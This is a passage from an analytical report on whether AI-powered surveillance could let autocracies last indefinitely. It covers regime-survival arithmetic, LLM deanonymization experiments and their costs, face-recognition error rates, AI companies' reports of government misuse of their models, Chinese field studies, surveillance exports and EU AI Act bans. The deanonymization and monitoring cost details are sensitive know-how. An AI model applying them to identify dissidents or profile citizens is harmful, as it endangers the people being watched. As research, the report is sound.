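| 1.7% | 60 years | 19% | 1 in 17 million |
| 0.33% | 300 years | 72% | 3.6% |
| 0.07% | 1,440 years | 93% | 50% |

If surveillance halved a regime's yearly risk of ending, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from 3.6% to 19%. That would be bad enough to make the national version of the claim worth worrying about. But the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be negligible. For an even chance of that, the regime would have to cut its yearly risk to 1/48 of the original level.

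Surveillance of the public can't do this alone unless nearly all of the risk comes from the public. If popular revolt accounted for half of the 3.3% and AI surveillance eliminated it, the regime would still face a risk of 1.7% a year from wars, coups and reforming successors, which would put it on the second row of the table. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, these other causes could account for only about 2% of the original risk, but in Caplan's history they account for almost all of it.

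The same formula makes North Korea's survival less remarkable. A regime with a 3.3% risk of ending each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 76 years, so we would expect one in twelve or thirteen to last that long by luck.

A constant risk is a strong assumption, though, because some regimes are more durable than others and the fragile ones collapse first. If half of all regimes had a yearly risk of 10% and the other half 2%, the average life would still be 30 years, but 6.8% of regimes would last a century, instead of 3.6% under a constant risk. A small minority could be even more durable, and 65 years of data can't rule out that one regime in a thousand is capable of lasting a millennium.

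Regimes also don't collapse independently. If each of the 16 communist states of 1988 had faced an independent 3.3% annual risk of collapse, about two would have fallen within four years. Far more fell in the actual crisis, after decades in which most had looked secure. A long period of stability is therefore weak evidence that a group of allied dictatorships is safe from collapse.

The most important exception is a regime whose risk of collapse keeps falling. If the risk starts at 3.3% a year and halves every 30 years, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the regime has about a 24% chance of never collapsing. This puts numbers on the argument that a regime could become permanent in stages. No past regime has come close to reducing its risk this steadily for centuries, but a constant-risk table offers little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to let a dictator do so.

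### Why durable states buy more surveillance

It is hard to estimate the effect of surveillance by checking whether autocracies that use more of it last longer, because rich, well-organised states can afford more technology and would probably last longer even without it.

If strong states are more likely to buy surveillance technology, buyers can collapse much less often than other states even if the technology is useless. Suppose half of all autocracies are strong states with a 2% risk of collapse each year, and the other half are weak states with a 6% risk. Suppose also that four-fifths of the strong states buy the technology, but only one-fifth of the weak ones do. Buyers would collapse at a rate of 2.8% a year and the rest at 5.2%. A researcher who ignored the strength of the states would conclude that the technology nearly halves the risk.

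The error can also go the other way. Governments that expect a revolt have the most reason to buy surveillance technology, and if many of them fall anyway, the technology will look less effective than it is. Lichter and colleagues found such problems in the Stasi data. Across all the counties, informer density was related to most of the local characteristics they examined, and the estimated harm grew when they used the district borders to correct for this. Researchers who compare whole countries rarely have anything as useful. They would need something that gave one regime better technology than another without also making it richer or more threatened, such as a foreign supplier's decision to stop selling to one of them.

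Even a perfect comparison of recent regimes could only measure the change in risk over the years since they bought the technology, so any claim about whether the effect lasts for centuries would still be an extrapolation.

### What no past regime had

The regimes whose endings historians can study all lacked automated analysis. The Stasi left around 39 million index cards and about 100 kilometres of paper files, and its officers had to find the connections in them by hand. Software might have identified future protest leaders while there were still only a few of them. This might have prevented the crowds of 1989 from forming, but we can't determine this from the East German case.

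The Stasi depended on 280,000 people who could lose their nerve, and when the regime was in danger, many of its officers were burning evidence. A government that automated their work would still need people willing to use force, or machines that could, once a crowd had gathered.

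## Technical tests of what AI adds to surveillance

Researchers have measured how well software can do some of the work that Stasi officers did by hand, and sometimes how much it costs. Their results mostly concern the step of the argument about cost.

### Identifying anonymous writers

People who write under a false name often reveal who they are through small details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which four known times and locations were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. But such methods needed structured data, so someone who only posted comments under a pseudonym was fairly safe unless an investigator was willing to work for hours on the case.

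Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues, summarising that study, say the models' advantage over a skilled investigator was their lower cost, and that they didn't necessarily notice anything the investigator would have missed. The police could use such inferences to learn that someone is a nurse in Leeds and still not know her name.

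Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could also find the name of an account's owner. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and web access. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67% recall). It named another 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, a government could run the agent once on 50 million accounts for between $50 million and $200 million.

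In a larger test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their best system found 45.1% of them at 99% precision, while an older method, adapted from research on film ratings, found 0.1%. Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 27% among 100 million, although that is more than a thousand times as many candidates as they tested.

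These people were easier to find than most because they had put a LinkedIn link in their profile and weren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high as a result. The system did much worse on 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit. The researchers split each person's comments by forum and had the system match the two halves using only what the person had said about films. At 99% precision, it matched 2.8% of the people.

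People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a problem for organisers, who have to write a lot to persuade people.

The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It gave 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, though they couldn't confirm this. Scientists leave an unusually clear trail of publications, and nobody in any of these experiments knew that an AI system was looking for them. A dissident who knew could write less or leave out identifying details.

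### Recognising faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software that companies submit. In its one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In its one-to-many test, the software searches a large database for a face, which is closer to what police need to do to identify a stranger filmed by a camera.

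Face recognition software makes few mistakes with good photographs. In NIST's one-to-many test, NEC's algorithm failed to find the right person only 0.15% of the time, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in the latest round. But a government doesn't need the best supplier to get low error rates. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 on an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 at matching border photographs. It missed 1.08% of true matches at a setting that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people.

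One in a million sounds safe, but a surveillance system makes a great many comparisons. Suppose the police use that setting to compare each passer-by with 10,000 wanted people. The chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If the cameras scan a million people a day, they will raise about 10,000 false alarms. The police could require a closer match, but then they would miss more of the people they are looking for.

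NIST's low error rates also come from much better pictures than a street camera usually takes. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe the main images in their one-to-many test as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST also tests some harder images, including faces turned at least 45 degrees away from the camera. On a street, people look down, walk through shadows and wear hats, and the camera may be high on a wall, so we should expect it to miss more than 0.15% of the people it films.

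A higher error rate may not protect someone the police want, because the police get many chances to find him. Suppose, for illustration, that each camera misses 20% of wanted people. If the misses are independent, someone who walks past five cameras has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of escaping them all. The misses may well not be independent, since a mask could defeat all five cameras. False alarms also accumulate, so if each camera has a 1% chance of wrongly matching an innocent person, someone who passes five has almost a 5% chance of being wrongly matched at least once.

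### What AI companies have caught

AI companies sometimes report on customers who tried to use their models for surveillance. These reports are less systematic than experiments, but they describe real users, many of whom appear to work for governments.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in the West to Chinese security services. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download.

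Later that year, a user asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Another user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the organisers' names, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI thought these were individuals experimenting with ChatGPT, and saw no sign that whole institutions had adopted it.

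OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. A couple of weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports claimed that police teams were monitoring and profiling people with AI models on their own computers, and that 300 operators in one province worked on influencing opinion online. OpenAI couldn't confirm these claims, but if they are true, the operation still needed many people despite its use of AI.

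OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a request that was closer to mass surveillance. A user asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings about them. ChatGPT responded with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. Refusals are uneven because a request to smear a politician is obviously sinister, while correcting code or editing a report looks like ordinary office work.

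The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 are more serious, because its model Claude did some of the surveillance itself. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that users in China had Claude score social media posts by political sensitivity and pick out people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. Also in China, intelligence work on religious affairs that had taken "many teams of analysts" was done by a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

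These cases are some of the most direct evidence that AI makes surveillance cheaper. They don't show how much cheaper, because "many teams" doesn't specify how many people, and many of the thousands of investigations may have been bad. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also says that the company chose its most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical. Jacob Klein, who leads the team that found them, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

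Anthropic banned the accounts, but the system in Mali kept running on other models that the government had installed locally. All the surveillance cases involved Claude models less powerful than Anthropic's best, so a government may need only a weaker model that no company can switch off. The companies' reports also leave out any agency that used such a model from the start. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies use AI to process data almost entirely in secret.

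### The price of reading everything

A rough calculation shows what it might cost a government to have AI read everything its citizens say, as in Amodei's example. Suppose a country has 50 million people who each speak or write 10,000 words a day, for a total of 500 billion words. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and English text has about four tokens for every three words. The model would have to read about 667 billion tokens a day.

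Prices differ greatly between small and large models and change often, so the table uses three assumed prices.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per citizen per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $67,000 | $24 million | $0.49 |
| $1 | $670,000 | $243 million | $4.87 |
| $5 | $3.3 million | $1.2 billion | $24 |

Companies usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, but a short score for each citizen would add little to the bill.

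Human readers would cost far more than AI. At 250 words a minute, a reader would need 40 minutes to read one person's words for the day, and could cover 12 people in an eight-hour shift. The government would need almost 4.2 million readers on duty every day, so it would have to employ 5.8 million to give each of them two days off a week. That is more than one in nine of the population, while the Stasi's employees and informers together were one in 59. If each reader earned $10,000 a year, they would cost $58 billion, about 240 times as much as AI at $1 per million tokens.

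No secret police force has ever employed readers on this scale, so the comparison overstates how much money a government would save. The Stasi relied on informers to notice what was worth reporting. AI would let a government do something it previously couldn't afford, and the government might well spend more on surveillance than before.

The calculation also leaves out most of the system, including putting microphones where people talk, transcribing the recordings, and either getting around encryption or forcing companies to hand over messages. A day's text is about three terabytes and fits on one hard drive, but recordings or video would take far more space. The table also assumes that the model reads each day's words once. If it reread the past month's words every day to track how people's views were changing, the cost would be about 30 times as high. A government could reduce this cost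 by keeping summaries, but it would lose detail.

The government then has to act on the results, and token prices don't include the cost of the police who question suspects or the prisons that hold them. The number of suspects depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

### One dissident in ten thousand

Suppose one person in 10,000 in the same country is a dissident, or 5,000 people in all. The AI system flags 99% of dissidents and clears 99% of everyone else. It therefore flags 4,950 dissidents, but it also flags 1% of the other 49,995,000 people, or about 500,000. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a dissident.

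More generally, if *d* is the share of dissidents in the population, *r* the share of them that the system catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then its precision is

*dr* / (*dr* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

When dissidents are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. Catching all 5,000 dissidents would barely change precision, but reducing *f* from 1% to 0.01% would raise it from about 1% to about 50%.

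Lermen and colleagues claim to do much better than this at linking accounts. In one experiment, they split Reddit users' comments by date and matched the earlier comments with the later ones. They calculate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their system would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

By the formula, 90% precision when matches are this rare would require the system to wrongly match only about one in a million users who have no match. The test included 5,000 such users. A single false match among them would have reduced the precision to about 4%, so there can't have been any. But a system that makes no mistakes in 5,000 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of its answers would be right. The test was therefore too small to support the claim of 90% precision.

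Even if dissent were a crime, a court that requires evidence against each defendant couldn't convict anyone just for being on the list of half a million people, because each has only a 1% chance of being a dissident. A judge who requires individual suspicion should also refuse warrants to search their homes. The police would then have to investigate half a million people by other means or give up on most of the list.

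The same list can be very useful to a regime that accepts false arrests. The system has narrowed the search from 50 million people to 505,000 and missed only 50 dissidents. If an officer needed half a day to question each person, about 1,150 officers could question everyone on the list within a year. Instead of arresting people, the regime could also deny everyone on the list a passport or a promotion, which would do the regime little harm even when the software was wrong.

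False accusations still carry some risk for the regime. As in the threshold models, punishing half a million innocent people could make others, such as their families and friends, more willing to protest. People also have less reason to stay loyal if the police punish loyal citizens too. With these numbers, however, people are still safer staying loyal, because a dissident is 99 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged.

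That advantage could shrink if the system reassessed everyone daily. If its errors were independent from one day to the next, it would flag about 97% of loyal citizens at least once within a year, and a single flag would give the police almost no evidence of disloyalty. In practice, the software would probably keep wrongly flagging the same people, such as those with a sarcastic sense of humour, and rarely flag other loyal citizens.

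## Field studies and reports of AI surveillance in use

Chinese police have been buying face recognition for more than a decade, and the government keeps a database of its contracts. Researchers have used these records to check whether protests become rarer where the police have more of the technology. This is a fairly direct test of the claim that surveillance suppresses resistance. There is less evidence from other countries, and it consists mainly of trade records and individual prosecutions.

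### Unrest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between face-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. One, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

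When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a province and a county in size) rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought more face recognition in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

Comparing heavy buyers of face recognition with light ones would be misleading, as it is with whole countries, because the most restless places buy the most. The researchers got around part of this problem by using the weather, which the police don't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people in a particular city protest too. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have in each quarter. They then checked whether weather that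 favoured unrest led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of favourable weather was about a quarter smaller. The reduction was about half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about a half. It also measures how much AI dampens surges of unrest, not how much it reduces unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with the larger stock had roughly 6% fewer events, and once the researchers added all their controls, the difference was under 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But governments fall during surges, so a ruler might be satisfied with technology that only dampened them.

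Well-run cities might both buy more technology and handle grievances better, so the researchers also looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks. They found no comparable effect. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. However, face recognition, unlike the weather, was not randomly assigned to cities, and the police may have adopted other measures at the same time.

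The unrest figures come from news reports, so if cities with better surveillance are also better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest could fall while actual unrest stayed the same. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. These points make censorship a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI so far.

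The purchases helped the companies too. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. One plausible reason is that police contracts gave companies access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train their software.

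Caplan expected a regime to fall behind its rivals if it isolated itself to maintain control. In this industry, control and innovation have helped each other. But this is only one industry, and the researchers describe most of the new products as small inventions that didn't advance the technological frontier very far. The companies also export their software, so the finding doesn't show that an isolated regime could keep up.

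The unrest data end in 2020, before large language models were in wide use. Face recognition can identify someone who attended a protest, but a language model could also search a million private messages for people who are thinking of organising one. The study may therefore understate what the same police could do today.

### Cameras, software and street-level officials

Cameras by themselves seem to do little to prevent protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and linked their locations to about 136,000 protests. Cities with many cameras didn't reliably have fewer protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but perhaps slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away, so some protesters may have moved a short distance away.

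Cities whose police had bought face recognition did have fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. *AI-tocracy* likewise found that cameras without face recognition did not suppress unrest. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies measured cameras differently, one from street photographs and the other from purchase records. The conference paper's face recognition result is only an association, though, and cities that buy the software may differ in other ways.

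In the threshold models, surveillance could stop a protest by frightening everyone a little or by letting the police remove particular people. The Chinese evidence fits the second explanation better, since a camera that can't identify anyone still frightens people who walk past. If the second explanation is right, a law that allowed cameras but banned face recognition could remove much of the effect on protest.

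*AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the claim that AI lowers the cost of surveillance, although the finding concerns new hiring and doesn't show how much money the departments saved.

China still uses a great many people to watch its citizens. Grid workers, for example, monitor the households in a small area and mediate disputes. They have often neglected this work because it is tedious and sometimes risky, and their superiors couldn't see whether they were doing it. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied 51,611 government contracts and found that cities now monitor the grid workers too. The workers have to carry phones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol.

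*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) reports that cities that monitored their grid workers in this way had a statistically significant decrease in protests. A statistically significant decrease can still be small. The summary also says the Chinese government has "solved" the problem of shirking, which is a stronger claim than the result it reports.

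Even so, Zhang's finding weakens one objection to the resistance step, which is that a surveillance state depends on bored and unreliable junior staff. It does less to answer the objection about coups. Phone tracking can show that a grid worker walked his route, but checking attendance in this way would not reveal that a minister who comes to work on time is plotting against the leader.

### More arrests and fewer clinics

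Before face recognition became common, China had built a large digital surveillance system called the Golden Shield Project. In its first phase, local police received population databases, software that searched websites for keywords, and identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the person from travelling. The second phase added street cameras.

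The government introduced the system in stages, so *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) could compare counties that had it with counties still waiting for it. The study looked at whether the gap between the two groups changed once the system was complete. This removes the effect of fixed differences between counties, such as one being in a poorer region.

Counties where the first phase was complete spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. The figures come from two methods, one of which should overestimate the increase and the other underestimate it, so the true increase is probably between them. Cheaper surveillance therefore didn't reduce security budgets. The police may have paid less to identify each suspect, but they seem to have spent money acting on what they learned.

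In the second phase, counties that piloted the camera system had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average county had only 0.13 a year, so the number almost doubled. If the effect was the same in all 660 or so pilot counties, it came to about 66 more prisoners a year. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where the authorities arrest far more activists than elsewhere.

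These numbers suggest very selective repression. Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't tell radicals from moderates has to give everyone benefits to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can imprison them and spend less on everybody else.

The spending data fit this theory. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with completed systems. After the camera pilots, the number of hospital beds also grew more slowly in the pilot counties than in others. Someone who never criticised the government could be worse off because the police had become better at finding its critics. Carvalho predicts that elites will stop making concessions when robots can do the population's work. Xu found a much milder version of this among officials who still needed the population.

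### How lasting is self-censorship?

Schneier and Penney expect much of the harm from surveillance to come from people censoring themselves. Self-censorship is hard to study in a dictatorship because people also hide their opinions from interviewers.

Xu tried to get around this with an experiment that compared digital surveillance with human informers. Both deterred political participation, according to the abstract of a talk in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). He then checked the result against a nationally representative survey and events surrounding a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Because digital surveillance intrudes less on people's lives than informers do, he expects it to spread quickly without much resistance.

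In East Germany, by contrast, Lichter and colleagues found that places with more Stasi informers still had less trust many years later. Microphones don't make people suspect their relatives of spying, so digital surveillance may damage personal relationships less. That would be good for the people living under it, but the regime would also face less of the resentment that informers cause.

Fear of digital surveillance may wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) examines two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first, but the effect diminished over time, and strengthening the surveillance didn't restore it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to being watched and revised their estimates of the risk of breaking the rules.

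This study is about everyday compliance, and people who ignore a camera when they break a minor rule might still be afraid to protest in front of it. Still, the result casts doubt on any theory that fear of surveillance keeps a population permanently docile. Anastasopoulos and Lian warned that people could suddenly see through a regime's bluff, and Chen and Zhan's findings suggest that this might also happen gradually. Using surveillance to identify people is less vulnerable to this problem, because the police can arrest an organiser who no longer fears them.

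### The trade in surveillance technology

Most export deals for surveillance AI involve sellers outside China. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries exported surveillance AI to 136. China accounted for 250 of the deals, or about 15%, and the United States for 215. If the count includes only "smart city" systems, which usually involve monitoring public places, Germany comes second after China.

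China stands out for its customers. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 and 2.4 respectively. Even after allowing for the possibility that China sells more of every advanced technology to autocracies and weak democracies, the researchers found that its surveillance AI exports were skewed towards them by about 22 percentage points, while American exports showed no such skew.

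Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. Mature democracies didn't, and purchases of other advanced technologies didn't increase similarly. Elections in autocracies and weak democracies tended to become less fair in the years when they bought surveillance AI from China.

This doesn't show that face recognition damaged the elections. A government frightened by protests may buy cameras, harass the opposition and close newspapers in the same year, and would probably do the last two without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues describe the imports as part of a broader effort to consolidate control. Their measure of unrest is also broad, since it includes news of investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

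The information on deals comes from press releases and news reports, so secret sales are missing, and a signed contract doesn't show what the buyer did with the system. The researchers knew the price of only about one deal in twenty. The median price of those deals was around $22 million for both Chinese and other suppliers, an amount most governments can afford.

More recent reports suggest that autocracies get surveillance technology from several sources. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes an investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories that found Iran had acquired FindFace, a Russian face-recognition system. ARTICLE 19 concluded in February 2026 that Iran's control of the internet depends heavily on Chinese technology. Up to 80% of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 also came from China, though Russian companies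 sold them under their own brands.

This limits what any one country could achieve by banning exports. An American ban that worked perfectly would have stopped about 13% of the deals in the trade study, and many of the buyers could have bought elsewhere. A ban might do more if the country imposing it controlled a component that other suppliers needed.

### Xinjiang

Sania and colleagues cite research that describes policing with big data in Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs, as a new form of pre-emptive repression. Statistical studies that average across China are a poor guide to the places where repression is most severe. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40% of the total in Xinjiang. Xu excluded the region from one of his tests because arrests there were so unusual.

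The effects might be much larger in Xinjiang than in a typical prefecture. Elsewhere, police use face recognition to find a few organisers, and they have some reason to avoid angering everyone else. If a government treats an entire ethnic group as suspect, it doesn't need accurate predictions to decide whom to watch. Xinjiang is strong evidence of how abusively a government can use such a system, but weaker evidence of how much AI adds, because the government was also willing to repress people there by other means.

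### Prosecutions in Russia

In February 2026, a 15-year-old girl from the Stavropol region marked a bus stop with the surname of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison. In June she was sentenced to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Global Voices reports that the police used surveillance footage to identify both her and a pensioner in Astrakhan, who was sentenced to three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings.

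Neither case shows that AI changed the outcome. An officer who watched a recording of one bus stop might have recognised a local teenager without any software. The evidence from Moscow is clearer. After protests in 2021, police used face recognition to find people who had taken part. They arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally. He received a four-year sentence and was paroled after a year and a half. According to the journalist Andrei Zakharov, more than 220,000 video devices in the city were connected to a single data storage and processing centre by 2023.

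Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the police have used the same methods against people who paint anti-war graffiti or set fire to military enlistment offices. Arson is a crime in free countries too, so not all of these arrests are political repression.

The threshold models assume that people rely on safety in numbers when they decide whether to protest. A large crowd offers much less protection if the police can film it and arrest people at home over the following month. Everyone's threshold should then rise, so some protests that would once have grown will not. The police would still struggle to arrest half a million people.

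Russian police can also monitor what people write. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites work on the Oculus Project, which searches online text for restricted material and monitors the people who share it. Some convictions require no surveillance. Boris Nadezhdin, a politician who tried to run against Vladimir Putin in 2024, briefly held up a picture of Navalny in an online interview in 2023. AP's *A Putin critic is convicted on charges that will keep from campaigning* (2026) reports that a court convicted him in July 2026 of displaying extremist symbols. The fine was 1,000 rubles, about $13, but the conviction kept him out of the September parliamentary election.

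Nadezhdin's conviction was selective, required very few resources, and depended on a compliant court, not on AI. The girl at the bus stop was also in danger mainly because writing a dead man's name can be an offence. AI lets the authorities enforce such laws against more people, especially obscure people who would never give an interview. It is unclear how many more, because the few reported cases don't show what share of offenders the police find or how many people have kept quiet as a result.

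### Can democracies reverse it?

In the trade study, mature democracies averaged 18.2 surveillance AI import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, partly because mature democracies are richer. Police in democracies also use the technology. Sania and colleagues cite the British government's 2025 announcement of live face recognition to catch "high-harm offenders".

So far, buying surveillance AI doesn't seem to have turned mature democracies into autocracies. Beraja and colleagues found that the quality of elections didn't decline when mature democracies imported it from China. This fits the argument in PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that the effects depend heavily on a country's existing institutions and civil society. The election finding is only modestly reassuring, because the study covered 14 years at most,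 and a bad government may come to power much later and use the surveillance system that a good one left behind.

The United States has scaled back surveillance before, though the case involved phone records and not AI. Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance programmes in June 2013. Two years later, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which Xu says significantly curtailed the government's sweeping surveillance of phone calls. Xu contrasts this with dictatorships, where digital surveillance kept increasing because governments paid less attention to public opinion and the courts.

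Congress acted because one contractor leaked the files to the public. Barak fears that replacing officials with AI agents would remove this safeguard. The reversal was also incomplete, because a law against collecting one kind of record does little to stop agencies from buying other records from commercial sellers.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites reports that the Israeli military has used face recognition at checkpoints, and on footage from cameras and drones, to identify people in Gaza. Israeli voters could stop this, but the people being identified can't vote in Israeli elections, so elections are less likely to help them.

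Surveillance AI is probably hardest to remove in weak democracies. According to the trade study, their governments tend to buy it during unrest, just as their elections are becoming less fair. Voters are therefore losing their ability to remove the government or force it to dismantle the system. This is the best field evidence that surveillance could help to lock in a regime, although it doesn't show that the regime will stay in power for long.

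### From fewer protests to longer rule

The Chinese estimates can be applied to the earlier example of an autocracy with a 3.3% yearly risk of collapse, half of it from popular revolt. If face recognition cut the risk from revolt by a quarter, as much as it reduced the effect of favourable weather, the yearly risk of collapse would fall to 2.9%, and the chance of surviving for a century would rise from 3.6% to 5.4%. If face recognition and cameras together halved the risk from revolt, the chance of surviving for a century would be about 8%.

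A difference of this size would matter to people living under the regime, but it would not come close to making the regime permanent. The figures could also be too high or too low. Most local unrest in China never threatened the government, and a technology that contains a wage dispute in one city might fail against a revolution in fifty cities. But large revolts sometimes begin as small ones, and preventing a quarter of the small ones might prevent more than a quarter of the large ones.

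The evidence also covers a short time. Xu found that the number of political prisoners was higher in the pilot counties for at least four years, but by 2017, five years after the last pilots began, the difference had disappeared. He suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean the system had succeeded, or that people may have learned to hide, which would mean it was failing. Other counties may also have installed similar cameras by then, since the government intended the pilots as demonstrations for the rest of the country. His data can't show which explanation is right.

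The Chinese studies compare prefectures that are all ruled by one party. They can show that one prefecture has fewer protests than another, but not that surveillance will keep the party in power longer, because if the party loses power, it will lose all the prefectures at about the same time. A longer study of the same kind would have the same limitation.

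## What existing and proposed bans cover

Whether a ban would lower the risk depends on whom it binds and what it stops them from doing. The most detailed ban in force, Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, outlaws some of the practices that make AI surveillance useful to autocrats. But it lets police use live face recognition in certain cases, and the Act doesn't apply to national security.

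### Faces and crowds

One of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers AI that builds or expands a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras. Nobody, including the police, may sell such a system in the EU, put it into service or use it. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's series about these bans, points out that this one targets a step before recognition. The police can't use face recognition to identify somebody in a camera image unless they have a collection of known faces to compare it with.

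But many governments already have their citizens' passport or identity-card photographs, so they don't need to scrape any. The scraping ban therefore restrains private companies, and agencies that want to identify foreigners, more than it restrains a state that watches its own people.

The Act also bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. In practice, the term mostly means live face recognition. The police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life; and to look for a person suspected of certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even for these purposes, a country must first pass its own law allowing the technology, and a judge or an independent authority must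 approve each use.

These conditions limit whom the police may look for, but the software still has to examine every face that passes the cameras, even to find one missing child in a railway station. A city that uses the exceptions could therefore end up with much the same equipment as a city that hunts dissidents. A later government would only have to change the list of wanted faces, a small-scale version of what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

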